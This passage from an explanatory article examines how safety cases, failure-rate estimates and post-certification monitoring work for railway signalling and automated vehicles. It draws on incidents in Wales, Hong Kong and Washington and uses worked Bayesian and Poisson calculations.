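UL 4600 is more open-ended than EN 50129. The manufacturer chooses its own safety goals, argues that the car meets them and responds to long lists of prompts about hazards and common mistakes in reasoning. An independent assessor then checks the argument. The standard is voluntary, so a manufacturer needs to follow it only if a regulator or customer asks.

Governments combine safety arguments with fixed requirements. UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers automated lane keeping and requires prescribed tests and an audit of the manufacturer's safety documentation. The UN's vehicle forum was due to vote in June 2026 on a broader automated-driving regulation built around a safety case. In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a named company, the "authorised self-driving entity", responsible for how an authorised car drives, whereas responsibility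 for a train is usually more divided.

The EU's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, for fully automated vehicles, suggests an acceptance criterion of 10^-7 deaths per operating hour, although manufacturers can justify other measures. This figure counts deaths and covers the whole driving system, whereas the railway target of 10^-9 limits the unsafe failures of one function. The two figures are therefore not directly comparable, and the vehicle criterion may not be a hundred times more lenient.

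### Searching for reasons to doubt

The people who write a safety case generally want the train to enter service. Nancy Leveson, co-author of the experiment on separately written programs, argues that the format encourages confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that supports a belief and explaining away evidence against it. A team trying to show that its detector is safe may report that it detected all 3,000 staged obstacles, but never think to stage the kind it would miss.

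The best-known example is a Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry found that people working on the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because the type had flown for decades. The manufacturer had left more than 40% of the hazards open, yet the defence ministry's project team and its independent adviser accepted the work. Haddon-Cave recommended calling such documents "risk cases", so that the people writing them would concentrate on the dangers.

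Supporters of safety cases reply that engineers who follow prescriptive rules can be just as complacent, and that a written argument at least gives critics something definite to attack. That is fair, but a written argument helps only if someone with the time and technical knowledge to attack it well actually does so.

One remedy is for the safety case to include attempts to refute its own claims. John Goodenough and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, and later Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, developed methods in which the people writing the case search for "defeaters", specific reasons why a claim might be wrong. For example, a safety case might claim that no fault in the speed monitor stays hidden for more than 24 hours. If the monitor tests itself only at start-up, a log from a train that stayed switched on for a week would contradict the claim. The evidence would be weaker if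 the engineers had tested the monitor only with faults that were easy to insert. A successful self-test would be no use if the monitor reported the fault but let the train continue.

The safety case authors must then answer each defeater or record it as a remaining doubt. The safe.trAIn project similarly listed the AI safety concerns it could not resolve. In both cases, what remains unresolved matters more than how many items were resolved.

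How much a search is worth depends on how likely it was to find a mistake. In the earlier example, an assessor was 99% sure of a rate of 10^-9 per hour but saw a 1% chance that a hidden mistake made it 10^-6. Suppose a search would find such a mistake 80% of the time, and it finds nothing. The remaining doubt is

(0.01 × 0.2) ÷ (0.01 × 0.2 + 0.99) ≈ 0.2%

The expected rate falls from 1.1×10^-8 to about 3×10^-9 per hour. It stays at 1.1×10^-8 if the additional evidence would look the same with or without the mistake.

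A search by the original authors may not reach 80%, because they are likely to repeat their own assumptions. A separate team, chosen and paid by the railway instead of the supplier, would probably do better, particularly if it included drivers and maintenance staff who know how people really use the equipment. There is little controlled evidence on how well such teams perform. If such a team would find the mistake only one time in ten, an unsuccessful search reduces the doubt from 1% to 0.9%.

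## Service records and failures after certification

Railways have used computer-based interlockings since the 1980s, and thousands of units built to SIL 4 or an earlier equivalent are now in service. Their combined record could show whether such equipment fails as rarely as the standards assume.

### Short's estimate for SIL 4 equipment

In *Does SIL Live up to Expectations?* (2019), Roger Short, a retired signalling engineer, tried to estimate that failure rate, including systematic failures. He took most of his figures from manufacturers' data sheets and assumed that each product's numbers had grown steadily up to the date of the sheet and then stopped growing.

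| Equipment | Units in service | Estimated operating hours |
|---|---|---|
| On-board units for European train control | 12,950 vehicles by 2018 | 3.0×10^8 |
| SSI interlockings | 750 by 2007 | 1.5×10^8 |
| Westrace interlockings | 1,200 by 2014 | 1.5×10^8 |
| LockTrac L90 interlockings | about 400 by 2014 | 0.6×10^8 |
| Elektra interlockings | 310 by 2016 | 0.5×10^8 |
| Total | | 7.1×10^8 |

Some of these figures are rough. Short counted only a third of the vehicles' gross total of 9×10^8 hours, because trains don't run all day and the total covered vehicles under contract. For LockTrac, he knew only that the systems controlled over 20,000 signals, so he assumed 50 signals per interlocking.

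Short knew of no accident that an unsafe failure of SIL 4 signalling had caused. Since a record of zero accidents does not mean that the rate is zero, he assumed one:

1 ÷ (7.1×10^8) ≈ 1.4×10^-9 accidents per hour

SILs refer to unsafe failures rather than accidents, so Short used data on drivers' errors to convert the accident rate into a failure rate. From 1992 to 2001, British trains passed signals at danger in potentially dangerous circumstances just over 200 times a year. Four accidents resulted over the period, or about one for every 500 signals passed at danger. Short allowed for between 100 and 1,000 unsafe failures per accident and rounded the accident rate to 10^-9 per hour, which gave between 10^-7 and 10^-6 unsafe failures per hour, the range for SIL 2.

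### How far to trust the estimate

Assuming one accident is less cautious than it sounds. If the true rate were 1.4×10^-9 accidents per hour, the equipment would have had a 37% chance of running this long without an accident, so the figure is an upper limit at only 63% confidence. At 95% confidence, the zero-failure bound is 4.2×10^-9 accidents per hour. With 500 unsafe failures per accident, that is 2.1×10^-6 unsafe failures per hour, which is in the SIL 1 band. Short would have needed three times as many accident-free hours to claim 1.4×10^-9 at 95% confidence.

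The ratio of 500 is also uncertain. It is based on only four accidents, so even allowing only for chance, the true value could be anywhere from about 200 to 1,800. Signalling failures may also lead to accidents more often than drivers' errors do, because a driver who passes a red signal may notice and brake, but one who sees a false green has no reason to. If so, Short's estimate of the failure rate would be lower, because fewer failures could have occurred without an accident, but each failure would be more dangerous.

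Short was confident that any accident of this kind would have become public. Railway Gazette describes one that may qualify, a derailment at the north end of Switzerland's Lötschberg tunnel on 16 October 2007. A dispatcher had decided to let another train go first. The interlocking sent a stop command to the radio block centre, the computer that gives trains permission to move, and the centre should have passed it on. At that moment the approaching train was switching between levels of European train control, and it derailed on a set of points. Short did not count the operating hours of radio block centres, so the derailment does not belong in his calculation. Including one accident would raise the 95% limit to 6.7×10^-9 per hour.

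Railways seldom publish data on unsafe failures, and this is the biggest gap in the evidence. Short had first-hand accounts of three, one of them during testing before the system opened. EU statistics show an average of just under 500 wrong-side signalling failures a year from 2011 to 2015, but do not separate electronic equipment from the rest. Some failures also go unnoticed, for example when a signal wrongly shows green and no train is near.

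If the two in-service failures Short knew of were the only ones in his 7.1×10^8 hours, the failure rate would be 2.8×10^-9 per hour, with a 95% upper limit of 8.9×10^-9. Both figures are within SIL 4. If the ratio of 500 unsafe failures per accident is right, and one accident was expected in those hours, there would have been about 500 unsafe failures. The same operating hours are therefore compatible with either SIL 4 or SIL 2, depending on how many failures went unreported. A few operators could narrow this range by publishing complete failure records.

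Short also worked out what fuller deployment data might show. He supposed that counting every type of interlocking would double the interlocking hours, and that each interlocking came with 25 axle counter units and 25 remote terminals, which connect it to signals and points:

500 ÷ (4.2×10^10) ≈ 10^-8 unsafe failures per hour

This figure is at the boundary of SIL 4, but Short calls it a conjecture. About 97% of the exposure comes from axle counters and terminals, and he guessed how many of those there were. At 95% confidence, the result would be 3.6×10^-8, which is in the SIL 3 band. Including many simple units also lowers the average failure rate without making an interlocking safer.

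More years of accident-free service lower the limit only slowly. If the units in the table stayed in use until the end of 2026 without an accident, the total would reach about 1.2×10^9 hours, and the 95% limit would be 1.3×10^-6 unsafe failures per hour. Installations since 2019 will have added more hours. But demonstrating a rate of 10^-8 per hour from accidents alone, at 500 unsafe failures per accident, would take 1.5×10^11 accident-free hours, about 200 times Short's original total.

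### Lost speed restrictions on the Cambrian line

Investigations of single failures can reveal what doesn't show up in such averages. Trains on the Cambrian lines in Wales receive their movement authorities and speed limits by radio, and drivers read them on a screen in the cab. On the evening of 19 October 2017, the radio block centre restarted itself after receiving a train's request for a stretch of track that the train had already released. *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch, explains the failure that followed.

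The restart erased the temporary speed restrictions from the radio block centre's memory. Another computer, the GEST server, should have sent them again, but the part of its program that did this had stopped, probably because of a corrupted database entry. The signallers' screen still showed all seven restrictions in place. Four trains ran without them the next morning. The fourth went through a 30 km/h restriction at about 80 km/h while approaching a level crossing. People using the crossing needed trains to run at the lower speed so that they could see them in time. Nobody was harmed. The fourth driver was the first to report the fault.

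European specifications required SIL 4 for supervising speed, but the supplier, Ansaldo STS, had developed the GEST server only to SIL 2. Ansaldo relied on a manual check to compensate. After each restart, a signaller had to compare the screen with a printed list before trains could move. The check depended on the screen getting its data independently of the upload, but the same part of the program handled both. When it stopped, the upload failed and the screen kept displaying the old data.

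No document required separate data paths. Ansaldo's engineers in France wrote the software requirements, and their colleagues in Spain wrote the code, probably without knowing that the signallers' check depended on separate paths. The hazard log required the display to match the radio block centre's data, but the test for this requirement did not cover a failure inside the server. The server could raise an alarm if its link to the screen or to the radio block centre failed, but both links were working and nothing monitored the program between them.

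The independent assessor, Lloyd's Register Rail, came close to finding the problem when it reported, in its most serious category of finding, that it had seen no full independent assessment of the GEST server. Ansaldo replied that the server had no product safety case because the French railway SNCF had not asked for one when ordering it for a high-speed line. Ansaldo instead supplied SNCF's review of the wider system, and the assessor closed the finding.

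But the French design was unfinished at the time of that review. Before the high-speed line opened, Ansaldo moved the restrictions into memory that survives a restart, which happened to remove the danger. Ansaldo did not make the same change on the Cambrian line because it considered the signallers' check sufficient. The EU specifications did not cover the server, so the notified body had no duty to examine it in detail.

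By then the line had been in full operation for about 58,000 hours. One event in that time gives an estimated rate of 1.7×10^-5 per hour, with a 95% lower confidence limit of 8.9×10^-7, almost 90 times the upper limit for SIL 4. These figures are not a fair estimate for similar equipment elsewhere, because this line was singled out for its failure. A high rate is still plausible for this line, because the radio block centre was restarting itself 10 to 12 times a year, and after each restart the trains' speed limits depended on a SIL 2 server and a person looking at its screen.

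Control centre staff now carry out a second restart and check the upload with a separate data logger. RAIB also recommended a technical solution that meets SIL 4. More than six years after the incident, a letter from Britain's rail regulator, *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (Stewart, 2024), recorded that recommendation as closed.

### A backup computer in Hong Kong

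In the early hours of 18 March 2019, two trains collided near Central station in Hong Kong during a drill for new signalling on the Tsuen Wan line. Both drivers went to hospital and left the same day. No passengers were aboard because the line was closed for the night. The *Investigation Report on Incident of the New Signalling System Testing* (2019), by the city's Electrical and Mechanical Services Department (EMSD), traces the collision to a backup computer.

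Signalling of this type usually has two zone controllers, the computers that keep trains apart. One is in charge, and the other stays synchronised with it so that it can take over. The operator, MTR, had set a strict availability target, so its suppliers, a joint venture of Alstom and Thales, added a third controller. To prevent an error in the first two from spreading to the third, they left some data out of its regular updates, and it had to rebuild these data when it took over.

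The data included "conflict zones", places such as crossovers that only one train may occupy at a time. Because of a programming mistake from July 2017, the third controller skipped the step that rebuilt these zones. During the drill, staff simulated the failure of the first two controllers with 34 trains on the line. The third controller took over without any conflict zone at Central, and automatic train protection let two trains onto the crossover together. The driver of one train pressed the emergency stop button too late, and that train, travelling at 19 km/h, hit the other, which was moving at 31 km/h.

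The suppliers had assumed that the third controller would protect trains as well as the other two, but their risk assessment did not fully cover it. Their design documents listed the data that the controller would not receive, but the list omitted the conflict zones, so engineers who checked the code against the documents had no reason to look for the missing step. More than two years of site tests did not reveal it either, because no test fully covered conflicting routes after a changeover to the third controller. After the accident, investigators simulated the same situation with the same software and the trains collided again, which suggests that a simulation of that situation before the accident could have revealed the fault.

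MTR's independent safety assessor warned in October 2018 that weaknesses in safety assurance could lead to an unsafe incident. In February 2019, and again on 5 March, the assessor reported that it did not believe the system fully met international standards, and that the chance of such an incident was unacceptably high. MTR postponed the opening by six months but continued the drills. The assessor's remit covered the system's readiness for passengers but not its readiness for tests with trains. EMSD's consultants found that people had mistaken a slide presentation for permission to hold the drills.

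After its own investigation, MTR blamed Thales for three errors, Tsang reported in the *South China Morning Post*. EMSD agreed about the programming mistake but added that MTR should not rely too heavily on its contractor. MTR has since promised to have the assessor certify tests with trains as well. According to RTHK's *New Tsuen Wan Line signalling system may come in 2025* (2022), MTR did not expect to introduce the new system before 2025.

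### Trains that disappeared in Washington

The Washington Metro collision of 22 June 2009, which killed nine people, involved signalling from the 1970s, before SILs existed. The signalling's designers relied on the fail-safe principle. In each section of track, a transmitter sends a signal through the rails to a receiver. A train's wheels short-circuit the signal, so the receiver no longer detects it and reports the section as occupied. A broken wire also interrupts the signal, so the system stops the trains.

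*Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010), by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes a fault with the opposite effect. A transmitter near Fort Totten station was producing an unwanted oscillation that resembled the normal signal and reached the receiver through the metal equipment rack. Five days before the accident, a crew replaced a component and raised the transmitter's power from 30% to 55%, which was within the permitted range. This made the stray signal strong enough for the receiver to report the section as empty even when a train was there.

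For five days, the system failed to detect almost every train that crossed this section. Each undetected train lost its speed command and began to slow down, but had enough momentum to reach the next section, where the system detected it again. On 22 June, a train that was already moving slowly stopped entirely within the faulty section. The system then sent the train behind it a command to accelerate to 55 mph.

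The fail-safe design relied on a fault making a section of track look occupied. A 1980 analysis of how trains could collide left out failures of the train control equipment. The manufacturer knew about similar oscillations but thought them harmless, and its maintenance instructions included no test that would have revealed them.

Metro had received a clear warning four years earlier. In June 2005, near Rosslyn station, a track section failed to detect two stopped trains, one after the other. Each time, the driver behind saw the train and braked, stopping about 50 feet short of the first and 20 feet short of the second. Engineers replaced the equipment without finding the cause. They also devised a better test, which simulated a train in the middle of the section, and a program that searched old data for trains the system had stopped detecting. But none of the technicians the NTSB interviewed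 in 2009 knew about the test, and Metro had no record that anyone ran the program monthly, as the engineers had recommended. Archived data showed that the Rosslyn section had intermittently failed to detect trains since at least 1988.

The control room was also receiving about 8,000 track alarms a week, or one every 76 seconds. The software classed them as minor and deleted them without requiring a response. Metro stopped using automatic driving after the collision and did not restore it on lines other than the Red Line until 2025, according to Fortune.

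### The record of driverless metros

If 50 driverless metros had 50 trains each and every train ran 6,000 hours a year, they would accumulate 15 million train-hours annually. Ten years without an accident caused by equipment would show, with 95% confidence, that such accidents happen less than once in 50 million train-hours, or 2×10^-8 per hour.

If each train has 20 functions and every unsafe failure causes an accident, this record corresponds to the EU's target of 10^-9 for each function. If only one unsafe failure in 500 causes an accident, the same record supports a claim of only 5×10^-7 for each function. A good accident record can therefore show that a metro is safe as a whole without showing that each of its functions meets SIL 4.

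Automated train lines have had accidents in service. In Osaka in 1993, a train on an automated line failed to stop at its terminus, injuring more than 200 people. In Yokohama in June 2019, a driverless train set off in the wrong direction and hit the buffers, injuring more than a dozen. A broken wire had prevented the command to change direction from reaching the motors, but the control system proceeded as if they had received it. In Kuala Lumpur in 2021, a manually driven train collided with an automatic one, injuring more than 200 people. That accident happened in the manual fallback mode, which a failure rate for the automation does not cover.

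Comparing accident rates on driverless and conventional metros would not isolate the effect of automation. Driverless lines tend to be newer and often have platform doors, which prevent falls whether or not the train has a driver.

### Recording events that could have led to accidents

Drivers detected several of these failures. One reported the missing speed restriction in Wales, and two prevented collisions at Rosslyn. A driverless train has no one in the cab to notice, so the operator needs automatic checks that compare independent sources of information. For example, a program could compare the speed limits a train has received with the list the control room approved. Another could raise an alarm when a train disappears from a track section before it could have left.

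Operators should count precursors, meaning unsafe failures and near misses that could have led to an accident, because they are much more common than accidents. Suppose a railway has 10 unsafe failures a year and one in 500 causes an accident. If failures double to 20 a year, the operator should notice within a year or two. The accident rate would also double, from one in 50 years to one in 25, but that change could take generations to detect.

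To calculate a rate, the operator also needs to record the operating hours, the number of demands and the software version. It should note which barrier prevented an accident, so that the railway can calculate its own ratio of failures to accidents instead of using one from elsewhere. The ratio also depends on what staff count as a failure. At Fort Totten, one fault left almost every train undetected for five days. The ratio for that accident is one to one if staff count faults, but far higher if they count each undetected train.

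Staff also have to save the data before they restore the service. On the Cambrian line, staff deleted the server's database and overwrote its event log while trying to get trains running again, so RAIB could identify a corrupted database only as the probable cause. In five Washington accidents from December 2006 onwards, NTSB recovered data from 6 of 11 on-board recorders. Shared categories for failures would help railways learn from one another. Britain's reporting standard had a form for European train control failures in 2008, but the form's categories were still blank in 2016.

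### Setting alarm thresholds

For a function with a target of 10^-9 per hour, the threshold should be a single unsafe failure. A function that met this target would fail an average of 0.0006 times a year across the example fleet of 100 trains, so one failure in the first year is much more likely to mean that the claim is wrong than that the railway was unlucky.

A threshold for more frequent precursors has to allow for chance. Suppose a fleet averages four momentary losses of train detection a month, and the operator wants to know if the rate doubles. If the events are independent, the Poisson distribution gives the following results.

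| Monthly count that triggers an investigation | False alerts at the usual rate | Average time to notice a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | One in 20 months | 1.8 months |
| 10 | One in 10 years | 3.5 months |
| 12 | One in 91 years | 8.9 months |

A threshold of 8 looks best if an investigation takes a day, but 10 may be better if the investigation means closing part of the line.

Network totals can hide a serious local fault. About 3,000 of Washington's weekly alarms meant a section had failed to report a train. Metro had about 3,000 sections, so the average was one alarm per section per week. If the alarms had been random and evenly spread, a limit of five alarms a day in any one section would have produced a false alert about once in two years across the whole network. With a train every five minutes, the section near Fort Totten would have reached the limit in less than half an hour. In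 practice, alarms cluster on worn equipment, so the limit would be reached more often, but that equipment needs attention anyway.

A sequence of alarms can also indicate danger. In 2023 a freight train with a broken wheel derailed in Switzerland's Gotthard Base Tunnel. The train triggered eight fault messages, and according to an expert report described by Swissinfo, the operations centre should have received an alert about two and a half minutes before the derailment. Neither the system nor the staff detected the danger. Software that grouped messages by train as well as by piece of equipment might have detected it.

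### Revising the rate after a failure

An operator can update the estimated rate with Bayes' rule. In the earlier example, an assessor was 99% sure that a function fails at 10^-9 per hour and saw a 1% chance that the true rate was 10^-6. Suppose the function fails unsafely once in the first year, when the fleet runs 600,000 train-hours. The probability of exactly one failure is λTe^(−λT), which is 0.0006 at the lower rate and 0.33 at the higher one. The chance that the higher rate is the true one becomes

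(0.01 × 0.33) ÷ (0.01 × 0.33 + 0.99 × 0.0006) ≈ 85%

The expected rate rises to 8.5×10^-7 per hour, so the operator should expect about one more failure every two years.

| Record of the fleet | Chance that the rate is 10^-6 | Expected rate per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Before service | 1% | 1.1×10^-8 |
| One year, no failure | 0.6% | 6.5×10^-9 |
| One year, one failure | 85% | 8.5×10^-7 |
| Ten years, one failure | 2.5% | 2.6×10^-8 |

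A failure-free year changes the estimate much less than one failure does. The last row looks reassuring partly because a function that fails at 10^-6 per hour would probably have failed about six times in ten years, and partly because the assessor considered only two rates. If the assessor had also allowed a 1% chance of 10^-7, that rate would now have a probability of about 35%, and the expected rate would be 5.2×10^-8. An assessor should therefore include intermediate rates from the start.

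The operator can act before the calculation is finished by lowering speeds, adding a manual check or withdrawing the equipment while engineers look for the cause. Repairing the fault should lower the estimated failure rate, but not straight back to 10^-9. If the engineers are 90% sure that the repair works and the first-year failure had raised the estimate to 8.5×10^-7, the expected rate is still about 8.6×10^-8, or 86 times the original claim. They should also ask why testing missed the mistake, because it may have missed others for the same reason.

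Other railways may use the same design. After the Washington collision, the NTSB made recommendations to six other American transit agencies with similar track equipment. The supplier is usually best placed to tell other users about a failure, since it knows who bought the product and which version they have.

### Reassessing changes

Changes contributed to all three failures that investigators examined. In Washington, the NTSB found that the new component, which came from a different manufacturer, was functionally equivalent to the old one. The collision happened because the higher power setting exposed an existing fault. The work needed a test to confirm that the system could still detect a train anywhere in the section, even though a maintenance department might reasonably treat such work as a like-for-like replacement.

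In Hong Kong, the change was a software modification whose requirements nobody had fully documented. On the Cambrian line, the danger arose because Ansaldo made a change for France but not for Wales. Anyone who reuses a product therefore has to follow later changes to the original and ask why the supplier made each one. Even a change made for convenience may reveal a hazard in the older version.

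Before approving a change, the operator should identify which functions, barriers and conditions of use it could affect, then repeat the tests that support them. It should assess several small changes together. EMSD's experts noted that MTR was adding a third controller while introducing radio-based train control on a working railway, and that those involved had not realised how critical the combination was.

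A known fault needs attention until it is repaired. Before new signalling opened on Hong Kong's East Rail line, Siemens and MTR found a fault, chose a remedy and treated the matter as temporarily resolved. An investigation panel called that judgement flawed, according to International Railway Journal's *Hong Kong East Rail Line signalling upgrade to launch following review*. The panel found that Siemens should have supplied, and MTR should have requested, a full investigation of how likely the fault was to occur and what it could do. That information would have alerted more senior staff while the faulty software was still in use.
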